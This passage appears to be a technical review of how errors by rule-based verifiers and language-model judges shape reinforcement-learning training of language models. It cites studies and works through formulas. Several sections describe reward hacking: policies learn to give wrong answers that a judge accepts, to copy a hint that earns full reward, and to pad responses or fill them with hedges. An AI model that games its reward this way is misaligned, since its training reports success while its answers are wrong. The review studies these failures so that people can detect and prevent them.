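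The update favors correct responses only while T exceeds F. If the two rates are equal, a verdict carries no information about correctness. If F is larger, correct responses get a lower average reward than wrong ones, and further training tends to make the policy worse.

The table applies the formula to a policy that is right 20% of the time. The second row uses assumed rates, and the last two rows approximate the rates Zhou measured for a reference-free judge before and after a policy was trained on its verdicts. The last column assumes that every prompt is equally hard and that the verdicts are independent.

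| Judge | T | F | Pass rate | Share of accepted responses that are wrong | Advantage of correct over wrong | Groups of eight with no update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 2.50 | 17% |
| Accurate | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 8% | 2.30 | 16% |
| Reference-free, before training | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 73% | 0.68 | 7% |
| Reference-free, after training | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 79% | 0.18 | 51% |

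In the last row, about half the groups produce no update because the judge accepts all eight responses. In most of the other groups, it rejects one response, which gets an advantage of −2.65, while each of the seven accepted responses gets +0.38. Nine in ten rejected responses are wrong, so the update mostly moves the policy away from wrong answers that the judge rejects. The policy can earn more reward by replacing them with wrong answers that the judge accepts.

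### What each kind of mistake costs

The two kinds of mistake can do different amounts of harm even at equal rates. Suppose one judge rejects half of all correct responses and accepts no wrong ones, while another accepts every correct response and half of the wrong ones. T − F is 0.5 for both. For a policy that is right 20% of the time, the advantage of correct over wrong responses is 1.67 with the strict judge and 1.02 with the lenient one, because the lenient judge's mistakes fall on wrong responses, which are four times as common as correct ones. For a policy that is right 80% of the time, the advantage is 1.02 with the strict judge and 1.67 with the lenient one.

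On hard prompts that the policy answers correctly 20% of the time, the strict judge rejects all eight responses in 43% of groups, so the policy learns nothing from those groups. The lenient judge leaves only about 2% of groups without an update, but it gives full reward to half the wrong answers.

Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances also have different lasting effects. If a checker always rejects decimals, a policy can learn to write fractions and still answer correctly. If a judge always accepts a certain wrong answer, the policy gets more reward by giving that answer than by honestly attempting harder problems and failing.

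*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* compares policies trained with a rule-based checker, whose errors are mostly rejections of correct answers, and policies trained with a small language-model judge. In a third setup, the judge reviewed a random sample of the checker's rejections and could overturn them. The table shows average accuracy (%) on six mathematics benchmarks.

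| Policy | Before training | Checker | Judge | Checker with appeals to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 |

Training with the checker produced a better policy than training with the judge every time, and the judge left the Llama policy worse than before training. Appeals lowered accuracy for three of the four policies, even though recovering correct answers should have raised it. A likely reason is that the judge also overturned some correct rejections, and the harm from these new false positives outweighed the benefit of the recovered answers. However, the differences are only about two points, and the experiment did not measure how many reversals were mistaken.

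### Errors that average out

If a judge's verdicts are correct except for random reversals, the expected reward is F for a wrong response and T for a correct one, regardless of the response's other features. The judge may reward a wrong response by chance, but it will reward similar wrong responses no more often than other wrong ones. The average update therefore points in the same direction as with a perfect judge, but it is weaker, and individual updates are less reliable.

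*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tests this on programming problems by randomly reversing unit-test results. The policy's average unit-test reward peaked at 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, 0.869 at 30%, 0.851 at 40%, and 0.781 at 50%. In a separate comparison with equal error rates, rates of up to 20% lowered performance by only about one point at a fixed late stage of training.

With 50% errors, T equals F and the verdict is random, so 0.781 is roughly what the policy could reach without learning anything from the verdicts. Relative to that baseline, the verdicts added about 0.11 with 5% errors and 0.07 with 40% errors. Keeping nearly two thirds of the benefit with 40% errors is impressive, but the relative loss is larger than a comparison of 0.892 with 0.851 suggests.

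Each setting used a single random seed, and reporting the highest point of a fluctuating curve tends to overstate the performance of noisy runs. The experiment also gives little evidence about whether false negatives or false positives are worse. The peak was 0.896 with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, and 0.878 with the rates swapped.

### Errors the policy can repeat

A real judge's mistakes usually depend on something in the response. Suppose 65% of wrong answers are neatly laid out, and a judge accepts all of those and rejects the rest. Its overall rates are the same as in the third row of the first table, so the average advantage of correct responses is still 0.68 higher than that of wrong ones. But a neat wrong answer's advantage is 2.21 higher than an untidy one's. The update therefore favors neatness among wrong answers about three times as strongly as it favors correctness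 overall.

As the policy writes more neat answers, F rises toward 1 and the advantage of correct responses shrinks. Random errors can't cause this drift because they aren't tied to any feature the policy could learn.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* describes the same effect mathematically. When the judge's verdict depends on features other than correctness, the expected update gains a covariance term, which measures how the judge's errors vary with the directions in which training can move the policy. This term is zero for random errors, but when the errors are systematic, sampling more responses does not remove it.

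Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied a fixed judge that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones. They let q stand for the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Under an idealized form of training with tiny, exact updates, they proved that q grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

G stands for correct responses, H for wrong responses that the judge accepts, and N for rejected responses. Each s is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that makes that type of response more likely. The first term is positive if changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also tend to favor accepted errors over correct responses. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q because accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their frequency.

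In the simplest case, each type has one possible response with its own adjustable score. The condition then reduces to q > 1/2, so whichever accepted response is already more common increases its lead. In a language model, the responses share parameters, and accepted errors may be easier to learn than correct solutions, so errors can come to dominate from a smaller starting share.

Moya and colleagues found such a case in a small simulated task. When 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start of training, reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The same judge could help or harm a policy, depending on what the policy tended to write beforehand.

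They also tested a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing digits according to given rules. The judge checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was correct in those two digits but wrong in earlier ones, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% incorrect responses that the judge would accept, and 40% responses that it would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the judge accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct.

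If the policy began by reproducing that mixture, T was 1 and F was 0.43, because the judge accepted 30 of every 70 wrong responses. The advantage of correct over wrong responses was about 1.17, much larger than in the reference-free cases above. But T greater than F was not enough to protect correctness, because that condition compares correct responses with the average wrong one, and one kind of wrong response received the same reward as a correct one.

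The researchers built this task to make hacking easy, so the result is weak evidence of how often policies collapse in practice. But it illustrates why a developer may not notice a collapse. The record of prompts, responses and verdicts would be identical if every accepted response were correct, so more verdicts from the same judge cannot show whether the responses are correct. The developer needs separate information about correctness, such as a human check or a trustworthy reference answer.

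Moya and colleagues used such checks to identify errors among the accepted responses, then adjusted each update to make those errors less likely without slowing the initial rise in the pass rate. The policy reached 97.2% correctness when they checked every accepted response. It still reached 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them, probably because the accepted errors were so similar that correcting some also discouraged the rest.

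### Wrong reference answers

If a ground-truth reference is wrong, a judge can compare a response to it perfectly and still give the wrong verdict. A judge that follows the reference repeats the reference's mistake for every response to the prompt. Reference-free judges don't inherit this error because they never see the reference.

Suppose a quarter of the responses to a problem give the correct answer, 12, half give 14, and the rest give other answers. With 12 as the reference, correct responses have an advantage of +1.73. If the reference is wrongly 14, the responses that give 14 get +1 and all the others get −1, including the correct ones. On this prompt, T is 0 and F is 0.67, so the update favors a wrong answer over the correct one. If no response matches the wrong reference, the judge rejects them all and there is no update.

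In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) measured the effect on training. They began with a set of math problems whose reference answers were supposedly mistakes made by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Shao and colleagues had reported in 2025 that training on these answers worked nearly as well as training on correct ones.

Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong references and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases a checker had missed that two expressions were equivalent. They asked GPT-5 Pro for all the valid answers to each problem, compared these with the references using a symbolic checker and GPT-5, and inspected samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the original references and kept 12,769 problems with wrong references.

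In one study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with GRPO and tested on three sets of competition problems. Training only on wrong references gave lower accuracy than training on correct ones, with a loss of 8.5% on AMC, 9.0% on MATH-500 and 10.0% on AIME. The resulting policy did no better than one rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. Smaller shares of wrong references did less harm, and the loss was 1.5% when a tenth were wrong.

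The harm was not visible in the training reward, which averaged 149% higher with wrong references than with correct ones because the wrong references were answers the model already tended to give. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which training reinforces the model's existing mistakes and discourages it from looking for other answers. When given many attempts at each problem, the model solved fewer problems than it had before training.

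Replacing each reference answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 did even more harm, lowering accuracy to 6.7% to 27.8% below that of the starting model. Each problem kept the same number, so the resulting errors were not like random verdicts. Most groups of 16 responses would contain no match, but a single accidental match in a group would get an advantage of +3.87. These rare, large rewards for arbitrary answers could explain the collapse, but the experiment did not test this.

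To see whether ordinary human mistakes have similar effects, Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions to be translated into database queries, and corrected the errors they found in 62% of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. Zhu and Kang evaluated the models on a separate test set whose errors others had corrected, so the models could not score well by reproducing mistakes in the test answers.

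In these experiments, programs rather than generative judges compared the answers or query results. A generative judge might detect a wrong reference and ignore it, but developers usually instruct reference-based judges to treat the reference as correct.

### Errors of ordinary judges

In practice, judges make both random and systematic mistakes. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models as judges of rubric criteria and used 12 of them as judges to train Qwen3 policies with GRPO. The paper measured the judges against the verdicts of three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which later also graded the trained policies.

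The table shows results for some of the judges on the harder part of HealthBench, the set of medical conversations. T is the judge's reported recall, and F is an approximation calculated from its accuracy, precision and recall. Both are rates for verdicts on individual criteria, measured by taking the stronger models' verdicts as correct.

| Training judge | T | F | T − F | Score of 8B policy | Score of 1.7B policy |
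|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 4 Small | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| None (starting model) | | | | 0.16 | 0.08 |

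Most judges improved both policies, even when they were much less accurate than Gemma 4 31B. Mistral 4 Small's T − F was less than half of Gemma's, but it still produced more than half as much improvement in the 8B policy. This may be partly because each response's reward combined verdicts on many criteria, typically 11 to 18 per task, so some mistakes on individual criteria would cancel out before they affected the response's advantage.

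LFM2 24B is close to the point where T equals F. It still slightly improved the 8B policy, but the 1.7B policy ended below its starting score. The 1.7B policy's average response length fell from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49.

Training with Qwen3-8B as the judge also failed, although its verdicts were about as accurate as those of Gemma 4 26B. Two judges with similar error rates can thus train very different policies. The researchers did not find the cause. Qwen3-8B's errors may have been easier to exploit. The researchers did not repeat the runs with different seeds, so an unstable training run could also explain the failure.

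Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge in the evaluation setup and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B in the training setup. Across the medical, legal and financial tasks, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored one point lower on average than those trained with the best judge for each task. But the researchers chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing the training results, and they never trained a policy with any of the three most expensive judges.

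These scores also don't rule out reward hacking, because the stronger models graded with the same kind of rubric as the training judges. On the legal and financial tasks, average response length grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit, and by the end the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of responses. Plesner and colleagues could not tell whether the added length was useful detail or padding.

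### Does the kind of error explain the disagreement?

The kind of error explains much of the difference between these results. When verdicts are reversed at random, the average update still points in the right direction, and programming performance stayed high until the verdicts were almost useless. A wrong reference reverses the update for a whole prompt, and accuracy fell as more references were wrong. The policy that could earn full reward by copying a hint almost stopped answering correctly.

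The two papers that tested forward correction, a method for correcting judge errors, support this explanation. The method changes the weights of accepted and rejected responses according to the judge's estimated false-negative rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, which introduced it, reports large gains with artificially reversed verdicts. Zhu and Kang found no consistent benefit with wrong references, even when they gave the method the true share of bad references in the mathematics data. The correction assumes that T exceeds F, which is not true on a prompt with a wrong reference.

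Some results contradict the prediction that training helps when T exceeds F. In one experiment in the forward-correction paper, wrong responses had a 20% chance of being accepted, and correct ones had a 5% or 45% chance of being rejected, depending on their format. T exceeded F for every format, but training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with forward correction raised it to 31.9% instead.

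A bias in the average update can't easily explain that difference. Forward correction adds the same constant to every response's weight, which leaves the average update unchanged in the simplest form of training. According to the paper, though, the constant matters in practice because of small groups, clipping and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The way GRPO processed the rewards may therefore have harmed the uncorrected policy more than the errors themselves did.

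Random errors may also do damage that a test on the training subject does not reveal. In the same paper, training on mathematics with noisy rewards lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 60.7% to 50.0%. With clean rewards, the score was 61.1%. The programming experiment measured only unit-test performance, so it could have missed a similar loss.

The studies also differ in their models, tasks and training settings, and none compares random and systematic errors at the same T and F with everything else held constant. Moya and colleagues' simulated task comes closest to separating the effect of the kind of error from the effect of its amount. Its errors were systematic in every run, yet correctness still rose when only a tenth of the accepted responses were wrong at the start.

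## Which differences between responses each judge rewards

A policy can learn to prefer one kind of response over another only if the judge scores them differently. Suppose the policy writes four proofs of the same theorem, two valid and two with a mistake, and one proof of each kind has headings and a summary. A judge that detects only the mistakes gives the valid proofs an advantage of +1 and the faulty ones −1. A judge that responds only to layout gives +1 to the two proofs with headings and −1 to the other two, so the policy learns to add headings but not to avoid mistakes.

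These two differences also involve very unequal amounts of text. A proof might rely on the fact that a continuous function on a closed interval is bounded. Replacing "closed" with "open" makes the statement false, because 1/x is continuous but unbounded between 0 and 1. Adding headings and a summary can change far more of the text without changing the argument. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) describes a test that uses real proofs with single wording changes like "closed" to "open". It reports a dramatic drop in models' accuracy at detecting errors, although it calls the dataset noisy.

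Researchers at ByteDance argue that judges with ground-truth references reward small, decisive differences, while judges without them mostly reward large ones. Their evidence comes from unusually large-scale training, but they used the two kinds of judge on different tasks.

### When every score ties

A prompt whose responses all get the same score provides no reward signal. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines the share of prompts that do provide one as

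η = P( Var(r_1, …, r_G) > 0 )

where r_1 to r_G are the rewards of the G responses to a randomly chosen prompt, and Var is their variance.

Tied prompts can still affect the policy through the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with 190 math problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, so the penalty dominated the updates and held the policy near its starting point. *COPO* (2025) explains that ties tend to become more common during training because the policy masters the easy prompts and keeps failing the hardest ones.

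The judge's scale affects which responses receive the same reward. An accept-or-reject judge with a ground-truth answer rewards every correct response equally, regardless of how well it is written. A judge that rates responses without a reference can produce less justified ties by giving many responses the top rating. In *Poolwise* (2026), three judges rated responses from HelpSteer2, a set of general prompts and responses. The most probable rating was 5, the top of the scale, for 55%, 69% and 77% of the responses. If the ratings were independent, two responses would both get a 5 between 30% and 59% of the time, depending on the judge.

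A developer can break these ties by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probability for each. But the median of these averages was between 4.62 and 4.89, so many responses were only a few tenths apart. GRPO would magnify such small gaps whether or not they reflected quality.

Giving a judge a reference can spread out its scores. *QUEST* (2026) describes training research agents with a judge that scores the policy's report and a reference report separately, using the same rubric. In a preliminary test without the reference, about half the responses scored close to 1. Even with the reference, responses with similar scores were hard to rank. When a second judge ranked the same three responses to each of 45 tasks, the two judges disagreed mostly about those responses.

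### The ByteDance experiments

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two ByteDance models with about 25 and 150 billion parameters. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which predates GRPO and compares each reward with a second network's estimate of the expected reward rather than with a group average.

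Rule-based verifiers supplied the reward for tasks such as programming, where software ran the policy's code. For mathematics and logic, the reward came from a generative judge that compared the response with a ground-truth answer. For creative writing, role play and similar tasks, the judge compared the response with an earlier one from the starting model, which a scalar reward model had picked as the best of several.

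Shen and colleagues call this last arrangement a judge "without ground truth", but the judge still had a reference to compare against. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges that see no reference.

| Source of the reward | Typical tasks | Test scores improved until | Score differences between near-identical responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based verifier | Programming | End of training | Largest |
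| Judge with a ground-truth reference | Mathematics, logic | About step 2,800 | Smaller |
| Judge with a comparison reference | Creative writing, role play | About step 2,100 | Little or none |

Scores on the last group of tasks fell after step 2,100. The researchers attribute this to overfitting or reward hacking. They give a single figure for the scalar reward model and the judge with a comparison reference, so it is unclear whether the two declined at exactly the same time.

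The paper is also inconsistent about mathematics. It lists mathematics among the skills that improved and then declined in the first training run, but elsewhere reports that mathematics and coding scores improved steadily throughout that run.

### Measuring differences by edit distance

The last column of the table comes from an analysis of edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Turning "closed" into "open" takes four single-letter edits. Shen and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt and sorted the prompts into bins by the largest edit distance between any two of a prompt's responses. They then compared how far apart each judge's scores were in each bin.

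With a comparison reference, the judge gave nearly identical responses almost the same score, and the scores differed more as the responses differed more. With a ground-truth reference, it also gave different scores to responses that differed only slightly. The rule-based verifiers' scores for these responses were even further apart.

A math example shows why this might happen. If two solutions are identical except that one ends in 41 and the other in 42, a verifier or a judge with the correct answer can give one full reward and the other none. Two versions of a story that differ by one digit would probably be equally good, so a judge would have little reason to score them differently.

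Shen and colleagues propose that a policy that learns large differences early may become worse at learning small ones later. They therefore changed the training prompts and their order.

### Choosing prompts and changing their order

In the first run, the researchers added five million new prompts to an existing set of one million. The smaller policy's best overall test score was 37.7, the same as with the original million alone. Performance peaked at about step 3,500 and then gradually declined.

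The judge's scores suggested a cause. It scored responses from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning as good as the reference, and about 90% of the new prompts had scores above 0.5. The researchers read the responses and found that many high-scoring ones exploited the judge and were worse than the references. Hacking was more frequent and more severe at higher scores. For math problems, scores well above 0.5 make little sense, because a response can't be more correct than a correct reference.

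The researchers then adjusted the scores for differences between subjects, kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts, and added these to the original million. They call this selection Pre-PPO. They also changed the order of training, starting the policy on coding prompts alone, then gradually adding math prompts, and finally using the full mixture.

The table compares this combined method with PPO on the original prompts. The second test set is harder than the first, and the two share some prompts.

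| Policy and test set | Overall score, original method | Overall score, combined method | Overall gain | Gain in science and mathematics | Gain in coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, first set | 37.7 | 38.8 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| Larger, first set | 49.7 | 50.8 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +3.2 |
| Smaller, second set | 23.9 | 25.1 | +1.2 | +3.0 | +1.1 |
| Larger, second set | 34.0 | 35.4 | +1.4 | +3.9 | +2.1 |

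Human evaluators also preferred the combined method, scoring the larger policy 67.6 compared with 64.4 under the other method (p = 0.01). Of the five skills they assessed, science and mathematics was the only one to improve by a statistically significant amount. The evaluators noticed more problems with how code was displayed.

Most of the improvement came from the choice of prompts. On the second test set, Pre-PPO alone raised the larger policy's score by 1.1 points, and the new training order added another 0.3. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made the results worse. This fits the idea that high-scoring prompts are harmful, but the low-scoring prompts were also harder. The paper reports no run with a random 10% of the new prompts, a comparison that would have shown how much the selection itself mattered.

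Some details don't fit the explanation based on small differences. Pre-PPO removed creative prompts whose responses differed widely, which is consistent with that explanation. But it also removed math and logic prompts whose responses differed only slightly, which should be valuable if the explanation is right. Restoring those prompts improved the overall result slightly. Shen and colleagues also say that prompts with widely differing responses help training, provided they don't come too early, but they did not test this directly by ordering prompts by edit distance.

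The combined method also changed entropy, which measures how varied a policy's outputs are. Entropy fell during ordinary training. Compared with the original method, the combined method produced higher entropy on creative tasks but lower entropy on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. The researchers take this as evidence that the policy was learning finer distinctions in reasoning. The policy could also have become more certain of its answers after the early training on code and mathematics.

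### Was it the judge or the task?

The experiments can't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the task, because programming had rule-based verifiers, mathematics had ground-truth answers, and creative writing had comparison references. Creative skills might have declined first under any judge, because good writing is harder to define. Equal scores for two nearly identical stories may be correct, so they don't show that the judge is insensitive.

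The size of a score difference doesn't show whether the judge scored the better response higher. A judge that scored near-identical responses at random would also produce large differences. The scoring scale may also have contributed to the verifiers' lead. A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 gives two responses either the same score or the largest possible difference, while a judge with a continuous scale can score one slightly higher than the other.

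Edit distance is a poor measure of how much two responses differ in substance. Two correct proofs by different methods can have almost no sentences in common. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is crude and that long written reasoning increases it for every pair of responses. Outside researchers can't resolve these problems by repeating the analysis, because the models, prompts and test sets are private.

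Rule-based rewards resist hacking, but they don't always give the best results as training continues. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, results with the text-matching rule, which can't recognize a paraphrased correct answer, eventually got worse, while results with the trained judge kept improving.

### The same responses with and without a reference

Later studies kept the task fixed by giving models the same responses with and without a reference. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) asked six models to find the first mistake in 1,002 wrong solutions to grade-school math problems and 2,077 wrong solutions to harder ones. The models received only the problem and the wrong solution in one condition, and also a correct solution in another. The researchers also had each model rewrite the correct solution to follow the student's method, changing only what was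 necessary, and used that version as the reference.

The table shows how often four of the models identified the exact step, in percent.

| Model | Grade school, no reference | Grade school, correct solution | Grade school, rewritten solution | Harder problems, no reference | Harder problems, correct solution | Harder problems, rewritten solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
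| Llama-3.1-405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

Seeing the correct solution helped all six models on the harder problems. On the grade-school problems, it helped five, but Qwen2.5-72B-Math did worse. These results support the claim that a reference can help models distinguish between similar responses, independently of the task. But even with the reference, the models missed many of the mistakes.

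A correct reference solution may not be enough when its method differs from the student's. If the student introduces an unknown x and the reference uses direct arithmetic, few of their steps correspond. Most models did better when the reference was rewritten to follow the student's method. Qwen2.5-72B-Math did not, and its rewritten solutions often kept the original mistake and reached the correct answer by adding another.

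Finding a mistake is harder than rejecting a solution that contains one, and the models in this test were told that every solution was wrong. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) is closer to a reward setting because it compares scores for whole proofs. OpenAI's o3 graded the same proofs with and without a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, it overscored weak proofs (those scored 0 to 2) by an average of 1.7 points. Adding them raised its scores for strong proofs (those scored 5 to 7) by an average of 0.8 points.

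Without the extra material, therefore, the scores of weak and strong proofs were closer together, so random variation could more easily reverse their order. The experiment doesn't show how much the reference solution contributed on its own, because o3 received the marking scheme at the same time. The marking scheme mattered, since replacing it with a newly generated one made the grades less accurate.

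### Small edits that judges notice

Some small mistakes are obvious even without a reference. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) edited 720 correct math solutions and had three judges assess them without reference answers. They changed a single number in the middle of the solution in one version and only the final answer in another. In a third, they replaced the correct answer with the wrong one everywhere it appeared. In a fourth, they cut the last quarter of the reasoning but kept the correct answer.

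The judges were DeepSeek V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and R1-distill, an 8-billion-parameter model. Each assessed every solution three times, and the table shows how often the majority verdict was to accept.

| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter removed | 85% | 92% | 87% |
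| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Answer changed wherever it appeared | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Edit distance can't predict which errors V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 will notice. The second and fourth versions each differ from the original by one number, so their edit distances are similar, but both judges missed the changed number in the middle and usually rejected the changed final answer. That answer contradicted the reasoning before it, which the judges could notice without knowing the correct result. When Taşaltı and colleagues removed the contradiction by changing the answer everywhere, the edit distance increased but both judges accepted the solution more often.

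In the version with the answer changed everywhere, Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of solutions when the wrong answer was within 1% of the correct one, but only 26% when it was more than double the correct one. Edit distance also doesn't measure the size of the numerical error. Changing 999 to 1,000 alters every digit but increases the value by only about 0.1%, while changing 100 to 900 takes a single edit.

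A judge that compared only final answers with the ground truth would reject the last two versions in the table and accept the rest. Comparing final answers is a narrower ability than detecting small differences in general, and it may explain much of what ByteDance observed in mathematics.

The changed number in the middle may not have been a serious mistake. Taşaltı and colleagues edited the text without recalculating the steps that followed, so some changes looked like typos that a judge could reasonably have overlooked. They did not check each change by hand.

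Formal logic provides a clearer case because a program can check every step. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution concludes that something is "controlled" because it is "operational" and a "dispenser", but leaves out the rule connecting these facts. A formal verifier rejected the step, while several language-model judges accepted it, presumably because they filled in the missing rule themselves. This is only one example, but the program's greater sensitivity to a small omission supports the first part of the ByteDance ordering.

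### Training a judge to look for substance

Developers can also train a judge to base its choice on the differences that matter. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to first list the differences between two responses and label each as material or immaterial. A difference is material if it affects factual correctness, valid reasoning or compliance with the prompt. Length and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. The judge then turns the material differences into criteria, assesses both responses on each, and chooses a winner.

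The researchers trained this judge with GRPO, so ties were a problem here as well. If the only reward is for choosing the right winner, all the correct verdicts in a group earn the same reward, even when some rely on the wrong evidence. The researchers therefore multiplied two rewards:

R = R_outcome · R_alignment

R_outcome is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. R_alignment measures how well the judge's stated differences and criteria match a list that a larger model prepared in advance. If the list has four items and the judge's claims fully match two of them, a correct verdict earns 0.5. The judge can't raise this reward by listing dozens of differences, because the software considers no more claims than there are items on the list.

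The resulting judge, based on Qwen3-8B, scored 86.1% on RewardBench, a general test of choosing the better response. It scored 76.1% on RM-Bench, which measures whether judges notice differences in content and resist being swayed by style. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 86.7% and 72.5%. Both judges were less accurate when style could mislead them, but the trained judge's accuracy fell less. On the chat portion of RM-Bench, it chose correctly only 73.1% of the time. It needed no reference answer when judging, which shows that giving a judge the correct answer isn't the only way to direct it toward substance.

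### Differences that should earn nothing

A judge can also be too sensitive, giving different scores to equally correct answers. If a prompt asks for the name of a Wimbledon champion from 2019, Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct, since Djokovic won the men's singles and Farah the men's doubles. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) reports that Skywork V1, a scalar reward model, gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, who didn't win a title that year, −18.8. A policy trained on these scores would learn to prefer Djokovic to Farah, and even to prefer a wrong answer to Farah.

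The researchers measured two abilities separately. Discriminative ability is the probability that a model scores the better of two responses higher, and specificity is the probability that it gives equally good responses the same score. The researchers treated two scores as the same if they differed by no more than 10% of the range for that prompt. They tested four scalar models on the part of *RewardBench 2* (2025) whose questions have several equally correct answers. Discriminative ability ranged from 93% to 99%, but specificity ranged from only 35% to 45%.

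ByteDance's analysis could not make this distinction, because it measured how far apart the scores were but not whether the responses differed in quality. An accept-or-reject judge with a complete set of correct answers would give Djokovic and Farah the same reward, but if its only reference were Djokovic, it might wrongly reject Farah.

To see how a policy exploits false distinctions, Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model mostly on whether responses followed instructions, but partly on whether they used hedging words such as "possibly", a preference that was easy to learn. When hedging made up 20% of the training examples, the policy first got better at following instructions, then worse as it filled its responses with hedges.

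The researchers then gave the same reward to responses whose scores were probably equivalent. To identify these responses, they scored each one several times with small random parts of the reward model switched off and used the variation to estimate the uncertainty. With these rewards, the policy hedged less and kept more of its ability to follow instructions.

Merging can also hide real differences. For a reward model called GRM, merging raised specificity from 41% to 79% but lowered discriminative ability from 97% to 83%. The merged scores still gave a better result in one training comparison. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 47.2% of the MATH competition problems before training. Training with GRM's original scores and a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced this to 39.5%, while training with the merged scores reduced it to 45.9%.

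Merging improved results by more than one standard deviation in ten of 24 comparisons across four reward models, and never made them significantly worse. However, some of the margins of error were very wide. With Skywork V2 and a stronger penalty, average accuracy on MATH fell from 51.6% to 33.4% after merging, largely because one run answered the examples in its prompt instead of the test question.

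## How the choice of judge changes the range of outputs

A judge's scores change how often the policy writes each response it could already write. Two policies can solve the same share of problems even if one uses several methods and the other always uses the same one. How a judge scores equally good responses affects which kind of policy training produces, but so do parts of training unrelated to the judge. Knowing what training would produce if it worked perfectly helps separate these effects.

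### The distribution that training aims for

For one prompt, the objective with a penalty for moving away from the starting model is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_start(y) )

where both sums run over all possible responses y, and the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't raise the total. The derivative with respect to π(y), which is r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_start(y)) − β, must therefore be the same for every response. Rearranging this and taking exponentials, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does in its proof, gives

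π*(y) = π_start(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

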